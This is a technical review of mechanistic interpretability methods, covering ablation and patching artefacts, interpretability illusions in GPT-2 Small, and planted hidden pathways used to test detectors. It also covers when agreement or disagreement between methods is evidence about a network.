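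An ablation can do harm in two ways. It *deletes* the information that the component carried about the input, and it can also *spoof* later layers by giving them false information. For example, if a copying head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about other people, the head stops promoting the right name and also promotes a wrong one. Zero, mean and random-input ablation all delete everything the component carried about the current input, and so does replacing its output with a constant. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because its average damage is an average over the damage from constants.

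On the name task in GPT-2 Small, spoofing seems to account for most of what the usual methods measure. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random-input ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method with a more careful method, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to this method's, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and random-input ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

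Causal tracing also separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly when Li and Janson replaced the subject's token vectors in GPT-2 XL with a learned constant, instead of adding noise as the original method does. At the last token of the prompt, restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7%.

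Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least, is a better measure of how much a task depends on the information in that component. It doesn't make the total effect match the direct effect, because later layers can still respond to the change. The chosen constant may even be one that helps them compensate. Using a constant also changes the output by different amounts on different prompts, and each component and task requires training a new one.

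### Which assumption failed

A component's direct effect and total effect are different quantities, so they conflict only if one assumes that the rest of the network behaves the same after the component is removed. McGrath and colleagues showed directly that it changes. The reason is less certain, and each explanation implies that a different assumption is wrong.

| Explanation | Assumption it rejects | How to check |
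|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Later layers do the same thing after an ablation | Recalculate their direct effects |
| Rushing and Nanda | The final rescaling stays fixed, and ablated activations are close to natural ones | Hold the divisor at its original value |
| Gong and colleagues | Every important component already matters in the intact network | Remove the main components, then ablate the others |
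| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | A component's effect does not depend on the rest of the network | Patch in both directions |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Ablation removes the signal exactly, and later changes are a reaction to its loss | Vary the dose |
| Li and Janson | The replacement value only deletes information | Compare it with the best constant |

Several of these assumptions can fail at once. Rescaling and released opposition both reduce the total effect, and spoofing increases it, so a modest total effect may be the sum of large errors in opposite directions.

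Researchers still disagree about whether the explanation is released opposition or dormant backups, and the name-copying circuit would be a good circuit for settling this. An experiment could give all three main copying heads the same series of doses between +1 and −1 and measure each backup with both teams' methods. If the backups' contributions rose steadily from the first small reduction in dose, the backups would be counterweights. If the contributions stayed flat and then jumped, Gong and colleagues would be right that the ablation had activated the backups.

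## Patching that gives the right answer through a pathway the model does not use

Patching an entire MLP layer in GPT-2 Small made the model slightly more confident of the right answer, but patching a single direction inside that layer removed nearly half of its confidence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) reported both results in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and argued that the single-direction patch had activated a route the model does not normally use. Ablation may cause a similar problem by activating dormant backup heads, but the output then changes surprisingly little, which gives the researcher a reason to investigate. The mistake is easier to miss with the single-direction patch because the output changes just as the researcher hoped.

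### Searching for a direction

Subspace patching transfers only the amount of a chosen direction $v$ from one run to another, but researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. The researcher writes a simple program that could solve the task and picks one of its variables, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$ until patching along it changes the network's output as changing the variable would change the program's. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of patches after which the network's output matches the program's.

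The search evaluates directions only by the model's output, so it can select any direction that produces the right answer, regardless of the intermediate computation. To conclude that the model uses this direction for the variable, we must assume pathway exclusivity, which means that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway.

### A working direction made from two that do nothing

Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this assumption can fail. The network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The coordinate $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so they call it *causally disconnected*. The coordinate $h_2$ affects the output but is always 0, so they call it *dormant*. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

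Take a base run with $x = 1$ and a source run with $x = -1$. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the base is at $(1, 0)$ and the source at $(-1, 0)$. Let $v$ be the normalised sum of the two coordinates, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along $v$ adds

$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1, 1) = (-1, -1),$$

which moves the base to $(0, -1)$. The output becomes $2 \times (-1) + 1 = -1$, exactly what the network would give for $x = -1$. But $h_3$ is still 1. The answer has changed through $h_2$, which is 0 on every natural input.

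Patching the coordinates separately exposes the problem.

| Patched from $x = -1$ into $x = 1$ | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $v$ | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Replacing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect, and neither does replacing both, because the source's value of $h_2$ is also 0. The patch along $v$ works only because it takes the difference in $h_1$ between the runs and adds half of it to $h_2$. In this network, patching part of a component therefore has an effect even though patching the whole component has none.

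### The same pattern in GPT-2 Small

For a real case, Makelov and colleagues returned to the name-copying circuit. When a prompt mentions Mary and John and then repeats John, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on prompts with new names, places and sentence patterns.

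In an MLP, it is easy to tell which directions in the hidden space can affect the output. This one has 3,072 hidden activations, which its output matrix maps to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later. The table shows the average percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means its preference for the right name grew.

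| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part of it that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, as the toy example predicts, while the residual-stream direction loses hardly any. Later layers read every direction of the residual stream, so for that column Makelov and colleagues counted only what three of the name-copying heads read, which is why the last figure isn't zero. They also found that what the MLP wrote to the residual stream barely depended on name order in ordinary runs but depended on it strongly after the patch. Even when they gave the MLP random weights, they could find a direction with a stronger effect than the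 original one, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what this layer has learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix can write in nearly any direction of the residual stream, including the one that carries the message, so the MLP has a dormant direction. The MLP's hidden activations also reflect what is in the residual stream, so some disconnected direction will probably vary with the message. A search can then combine the dormant and disconnected directions.

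The argument also suggests an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can edit facts in layers that tracing doesn't point to. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit is meant to change the model, so using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in it.

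### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the model does use will often have a disconnected part. They illustrate this with $h_3$, the coordinate that carries the input in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that vector has only 20% of the original effect, so $h_3$ would also count as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' test.

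The 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its length of about 0.45. Subspace patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the patch's full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it weakens it. Rescaling doesn't vindicate the test, though, because the illusory direction also recovers its full effect. The toy network outputs a single number, so only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, can affect it, and both vectors reduce to that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The comparison between the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2 Small is better evidence that the test can separate them.

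Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas Wu and colleagues had found accuracies of around 85% when studying the language model Alpaca. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. A percentage of the logit difference can also exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the model's preference but has no noticeable effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that several components share the signal, so three patches of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that in the factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction need only produce one memorised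 answer.

The dispute is partly about which coordinates are natural. In the toy network, the sum and the difference of $h_1$ and $h_2$ both vary with $x$, and their effects on the output cancel. One could therefore say that the network has two real signals that normally offset each other, and that the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible, but they think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair, especially since random weights produce the same effect. They also admit that their argument treats MLPs and attention heads as separate units. The disagreement seems to have been constructive, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

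The MLP patch is poor evidence that the model uses this direction on ordinary prompts, because the patched MLP writes a strong signal about name order that it hardly writes without the patch. The patch is reasonable evidence that the direction can influence the answer, which is a weaker claim.

### When an unnatural activation does harm

Grant and colleagues also argue that the harm done by an off-distribution activation depends on the claim being made. They used the *earth mover's distance* to measure the shifts that DAS and two other methods cause. This is roughly the average distance one would have to move the altered activations to turn them into the natural ones. It compares whole sets of activations, so it does not show how often individual patches leave the natural distribution. DAS patches produced a shift even though they changed the model's behaviour as intended.

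Many such shifts are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a 3 with a 1 from another input will not change the output, even if the resulting combination of values never occurs naturally.

For the harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network with four inputs and three hidden units,

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
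u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if its units sum to more than zero. Class A has two natural activations, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to either class B activation changes the answer to A.

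| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0), patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1), patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

One patch produces the right answer through $u_1$, which the model also uses for class A. The other does so through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who saw only the answers would judge the two patches equally successful.

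Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched activation back onto the region that the natural class A activations span. The projection sends both patched activations to the same point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are zero, so both patches lose their effect. Grant and colleagues take the loss for the patch that used $u_3$ as confirmation that its effect came from the unnatural part, but a lost effect does not prove that a patch relied on a hidden unit.

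A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation gives the intended answer until a separate context value passes 0.75, then switches the answer to a third class. On natural inputs, the switch happens only if that value exceeds 1. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the shifts by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the program's variables. A small penalty reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. However, the penalty acts on harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and a smaller shift may still activate a hidden route.

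### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so there is no answer key for testing a detector. Liu and Chen made one by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads a direction $u$ in a later layer's input $\tilde{x}$ and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b),$$

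with the threshold $b$ set above the largest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent until an intervention pushes the activation further than any prompt does. If a patch produces the intended answer, and the answer changes back when the planted units are switched off, the patch has succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. They planted pathways for subject-verb agreement and for choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Some pathways used new units, and others drove one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual values. In the hardest version, the pathway drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

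Measuring the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one did not reliably identify suspicious patches on the pronoun task. The AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance, because patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

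Their alternative looks at what happens later in the network. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. Then they repeat the patched run with every neuron held within its range and calculate

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}.$$

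HPC stands for Hidden-Pathway Contribution. If a patch gives a logit difference of +4, clamping the neurons lowers it to −2, and the typical natural difference is 4, then HPC is 1.5. Even a large shift has an HPC of zero if it doesn't affect later layers. Liu and Chen also tried projecting each later layer's activation towards similar natural activations before clamping, which can detect unusual combinations. The table gives the range of AUROCs among successful patches across the four models.

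| Task and pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, neurons leave their range | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Agreement, neurons leave their range | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Pronouns, neurons stay in range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, neurons stay in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

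The high scores in the first two rows are partly built in, because clamping a planted unit to its natural value of zero is almost the same as switching it off. Liu and Chen therefore treat those rows as a sanity check. The last two rows are the real test, and no detector did consistently well on them. On Qwen's pronoun task, none was reliably better than chance. The scores for individual set-ups are also unstable, as rerunning one GPT-2 set-up on different hardware changed some of them by as much as 0.21.

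The experiment also confirmed that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one is available. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

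### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then looked for the same signs in models without planted pathways and counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. They added the name-copying task for this check in three of the four models. With full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

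They also ran a restricted search, in which DAS could not use the direction it had first found or the activation's main directions of variation. If the model's signal lay only in those directions, any success would have to come from something other than that signal. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, the search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The model's signal probably extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

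In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes on the agreement task were suspicious (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On the pronoun task, the share was 12% to 14%. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without planted units, nobody can confirm that the mechanism was wrong. Later layers may also respond to the clamping itself, which would distort the score.

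The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also misses pathways that run through attention. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as a safer place for DAS than the inside of an MLP, so their rates don't measure how common the problem is inside MLPs, where the dispute began.

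### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS normally looks for directions, so its map between the network's activations and the program's variables is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a map of unlimited power can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect match found with such a map therefore provides no information about how the network works.

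For example, suppose the map works as a lookup table. It translates each activation into the state the program should be in. The researcher changes a variable, and the map translates the new state back into an activation that produces the program's answer. This can work even if the network never computed the variable, because the map computes it, much as the nonlinear probe computed disc colours in Othello-GPT. Checking for unnatural activity might not reveal this. If the map always returned the activation of an ordinary input with the required answer, every later neuron would stay within its natural range and HPC would be zero.

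Restricting the map to linear functions rules out this kind of lookup table, but it also rules out any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. A more flexible map would fit better, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. The choice has to rest on an assumption about how networks encode information, and we can't test that assumption by measuring how accurate the match is.

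## Whether disagreement tells more than agreement

Agreement between methods means something only if they could have disagreed, just as a good fit means nothing when an alignment map can fit anything. Some people treat disagreement as the more useful result. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, wrote that a mismatch between two instruments observing the same object can be "an almost magical opportunity for discovery". Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built an interface that displays contradictions between explanations of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) so that experts can investigate them.

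The seven conflicts between interpretability methods support this view only in part.

| Conflict | Assumption that failed | What identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT | The labels match the network's own variables | Relabelling the squares, then editing along the new directions |
| Truth probe and dictionary features | Alignment with the probe picks out the features that matter; perhaps also that the probe reads truth | A trained mask for the first; nothing yet for the second |
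| First-letter probe and dictionary latent | Each latent stands for one concept | Ablating another latent with and without the probe's direction |
| Ordinary and sparse probes for harmful intent | Unsettled | Probes on the reconstruction narrowed the options |
| Causal tracing and editing | The best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it | Editing each fact at many layers |
| Direct and total effects | Later layers do the same thing after an ablation; the reason they don't is unsettled | Recalculating the later layers' direct effects |
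| Patching one direction and patching the whole layer | The patch uses only pathways that the model normally uses | Removing the part of the direction that later computation ignores |

Four of these conflicts were each traced to a single failed assumption, although Wu and colleagues still dispute what follows from the last of the four. The other three have more than one plausible explanation. The disagreement alone was never enough to identify the failed assumption.

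The easier cases had something reliable to check against, such as the rules of Othello or the spelling of a word. Wimsatt makes the same point about instruments in general, that how much we can learn from a mismatch about its source "is in direct proportion to what we already know".

Seven documented conflicts can't show how often conflicts are instructive, because researchers are probably more likely to publish a conflict once they have explained it. The general claim that disagreement is more informative than agreement needs a different kind of test.

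### The chance that an assumption has failed

Suppose two methods disagree 5% of the time when all their assumptions hold and 50% of the time when one of them fails. These numbers are only illustrative. Disagreement is then ten times as likely after a failure as without one. Agreement has a 95% chance if the assumptions hold and a 50% chance if one fails, so it favours soundness by only 1.9 to 1. Such figures are *likelihood ratios*, and they multiply whatever odds one started with:

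$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound})}.$$

The effect on a researcher's beliefs depends on the starting point.

| Chance of a failure beforehand | After disagreement | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |
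| 95% | 99.5% | 91% |

In the last row, disagreement raises the probability that an assumption has failed by less than five percentage points, because the researcher already expected a failure. Researchers can easily end up in that position. If two methods rest on seven independent assumptions between them, and each has a 65% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is only 5%.

In the first two rows, disagreement changes the belief more than agreement does because it is the less likely result. The current belief has to equal the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, so the less likely result must move the belief further. When the belief starts at 50%, disagreement happens 27.5% of the time and moves it by 41 points, while agreement happens 72.5% of the time and moves it by about 16.

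The advantage disappears if disagreement is common. Suppose sound methods disagree 60% of the time and unsound ones 95% of the time. Disagreement then raises the odds of a failure by a factor of only 1.6, while agreement raises the odds of soundness by a factor of 8. This may be closer to what happens with *feature attribution*, a family of methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The rates for probes, patching and dictionaries are unknown, so nobody can say in general whether agreement or disagreement is more informative about their assumptions.

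### The chance that the claim is true

People usually compare methods to learn about the network, and for that purpose agreement is more informative than disagreement. For example, two methods might test the claim "this layer represents the first letter". If each method gives a positive result for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, one positive result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

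| Results | Errors independent | Errors fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.43 to 1 | Cannot happen |
| Both negative | 0.02 to 1 | 0.14 to 1 |

The top left entry is $(0.9/0.3)^2$, and the one below it is $(0.9 \times 0.1)/(0.3 \times 0.7)$. From even odds, two independent positive results make the claim 90% likely, while a split makes it 30% likely. A split counts slightly against the claim because these methods give false alarms more often than they miss something. If both errors were equally common, a split would leave the odds unchanged.

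When the two methods make all the same errors, the second adds no evidence to the first. Even if they share their errors in only half of all cases and err independently in the rest, two positive results favour the claim by 4.4 to 1, less than half the ratio for independent methods.

Independence here has a precise meaning. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that likelihood ratios multiply if the results are independent once we fix whether the claim is true,

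$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H),$$

and likewise when $H$ is false. Using different equipment or different theories does not guarantee this. Stegenga and Menon describe a murder inquiry in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, a part of San Diego. Among these suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. A blond hair at the scene favours a murderer from La Jolla by 1.5 to 1, and so does a drop of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together count against La Jolla by 2 to 1. The example is contrived, as they admit, but it shows that two results can each support a claim and jointly undermine it.

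The more familiar danger is that methods agree because they share a flawed step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw an unknown structure inside bacteria with both electron and light microscopes, and they named it the mesosome. Most later concluded that it was an artefact of how everyone had prepared the samples. However, a conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it depends on a shared step. In 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues claimed that DNA carries hereditary traits, and they supported this with six kinds of chemical and physical analysis of material from the same purification. Critics replied that up to 5% protein could have survived the purification undetected. The claim was right, but the six results supported it much less strongly than six independent results would have.

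### What else a conflict can mean

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the set-up, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one. Conflicts between interpretability methods have the same limitation. Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind dictionary features and three behind probing followed by ablation, so a conflict between the two methods puts seven assumptions in doubt.

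Disagreement between methods is stronger evidence that some assumption has failed than that any particular one has. Suppose each of the seven assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, and the methods disagree at the rates used earlier. A disagreement then raises the chance that at least one assumption has failed from 52% to 92%, but it raises the chance that any particular assumption has failed only from 10% to 18%. Suppose a follow-up test detects the failure of one chosen assumption 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. After a disagreement, a positive result raises the chance that this assumption has failed from 18% to 66%. Without the disagreement, the same result would have raised it from 10% to 50%. Most of the increase comes from the follow-up test, so the disagreement is mainly a reason to run it.

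Wimsatt describes a strategy for finding the false assumption, taken from the philosopher Clark Glymour, who recommended testing each hypothesis in as many different combinations as possible. Suppose method A rests on assumptions 1 and 2, method B rests on assumptions 3 and 4, and they give opposite answers. Suppose we then add a method C that rests on 1 and 3. If exactly one assumption is false, and its failure always reverses the answer, then C agrees with A when 1 or 4 is false and with B when 2 or 3 is false. Adding C therefore reduces the possible false assumptions from four to two. Engineers find faults in circuits in a similar way. The strategy requires knowing which assumptions each method uses, and few interpretability papers state them.

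Some conflicts have nothing to do with identification assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls that different research groups got different results when they analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question. Choices that look harmless can also change the results in interpretability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and reports that the evidence does not hold up when they change. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) points to a more technical cause: a few entries of the residual stream hold a disproportionate share of its variance and distort measurements such as cosine similarity.

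Bugs and noise weaken the evidence that a disagreement provides. If they cause a disagreement in 20% of the comparisons that would otherwise have agreed, the disagreement rate rises from 5% to 24% for sound methods and from 50% to 60% for unsound ones. The likelihood ratio then drops from 10 to 2.5. Researchers can recover some of the lost evidence by repeating each method with new data and random seeds before they compare the two.

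The methods may also measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input the method compares against. If a model outputs $2x$ and $x = 5$, the feature contributes 10 relative to a reference of 0 and nothing relative to a reference of 5. Both answers are correct, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which method is right is usually the wrong question. Their survey doesn't cover mechanistic interpretability, but choosing a replacement value for ablation is very similar to choosing a reference input.

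In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much the image regions behind a network's chest X-ray diagnosis changed during the last stage of training. With the attribution method LayerCAM, the network InceptionV3 appeared more stable than DenseNet201 (an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++ it appeared less stable (0.643 against 0.690). The networks classified every image in the comparison correctly both before and after that stage, so a change in accuracy can't explain the reversal. Elangovan and Ting attribute it to differences in how the two methods combine gradients. Both results are valid, because one network can be called more stable than another only with respect to a particular method.

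Methods may also disagree because the network has no unique explanation to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *non-identifiability* and describes it as the deepest of the problems it discusses. If two separate pathways can each produce a behaviour, one method may find the first and another the second. Their descriptions of the mechanism then conflict, and the false assumption is that the behaviour has only one mechanism.

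### Agreement between related methods

These problems make disagreement harder to interpret, but agreement has problems too. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution methods that agree also predict the effects of interventions. They trained a dictionary-based probe on GPT-2 Small's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Three attribution methods (SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times input) then ranked 116 latents by their importance to the probe. To check the rankings, they steered the model along each latent and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

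With a nonlinear probe, the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 (rank correlation), but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The lowest of these was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. None of the three methods reliably predicted whether a latent pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful".

With a linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly, but only because of algebra. For a linear function, each of them reduces to

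$$w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight on latent $j$, $x_j$ is the latent's strength and $\mu_j$ is its average strength. Counting them as three pieces of evidence would be like reading the same newspaper three times. Their shared ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the steering effects and −0.05 with the direction. The probe's raw weights, which disagreed with the ranking, predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

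The shared bias probably arises because all three methods explain the probe, while steering tests the language model. A latent can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful". Some of the mismatch may also come from the test, since two words are a crude measure of sentiment. In a check with known answers, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and the attributions identified the changed latents with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The attributions therefore contain some information, but much less than their agreement suggests. The study covers only one small model, one dictionary and one task.

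Methods can also agree about a mechanism that doesn't exist. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after that study. Its own example uses a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could predict sentiment from the activations better than chance, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received. The paper cites similar findings that attribution methods, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction can all give plausible explanations of random networks.

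Such results amount to a high false-positive rate. If each of two independent methods gave a positive result for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, two positive results would favour the claim by only 1.3 to 1. Adding more methods of this quality would help very little. Comparing a trained network with a random one gives a better idea of the false-positive rate than comparing accuracy with chance, and several Othello-GPT experiments included a random network for this comparison.

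### The case for agreement

Wimsatt's account already makes the value of agreement depend on independence. He calls a result *robust* if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it, and he compares two ways of organising an argument. If a conclusion needs $m$ steps in a row, each with probability $p$ of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is $(1-p)^m$. If $m$ independent routes lead to the conclusion instead, each with probability $p$ of failing, the chance that they all fail is $p^m$. With $p = 0.1$ and $m = 5$, the chain has a 41% chance of containing an error, while the chance that all five routes fail is 1 in 100,000. An interpretability claim that rests on one method is usually a chain, because every assumption behind the method has to hold.

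Wimsatt also describes how this can go wrong. By the late 1970s, biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups rather than on individuals. Nearly all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. When Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles, it had strong effects over a wide range of conditions. Wade then examined the models and found five simplifying assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker. It took a conflict with an experiment to expose the problem, which supports the case for disagreement. But Wade still had to examine the models to find the cause, and he found five causes instead of one.

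Epidemiologists have turned the requirement of independence into a procedure called triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (2016) defines it as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Agreement is most convincing when those biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research* (2025) accepts that each new study will almost certainly have its own weaknesses, but argues that consistent results are much firmer if the studies rest on different assumptions.

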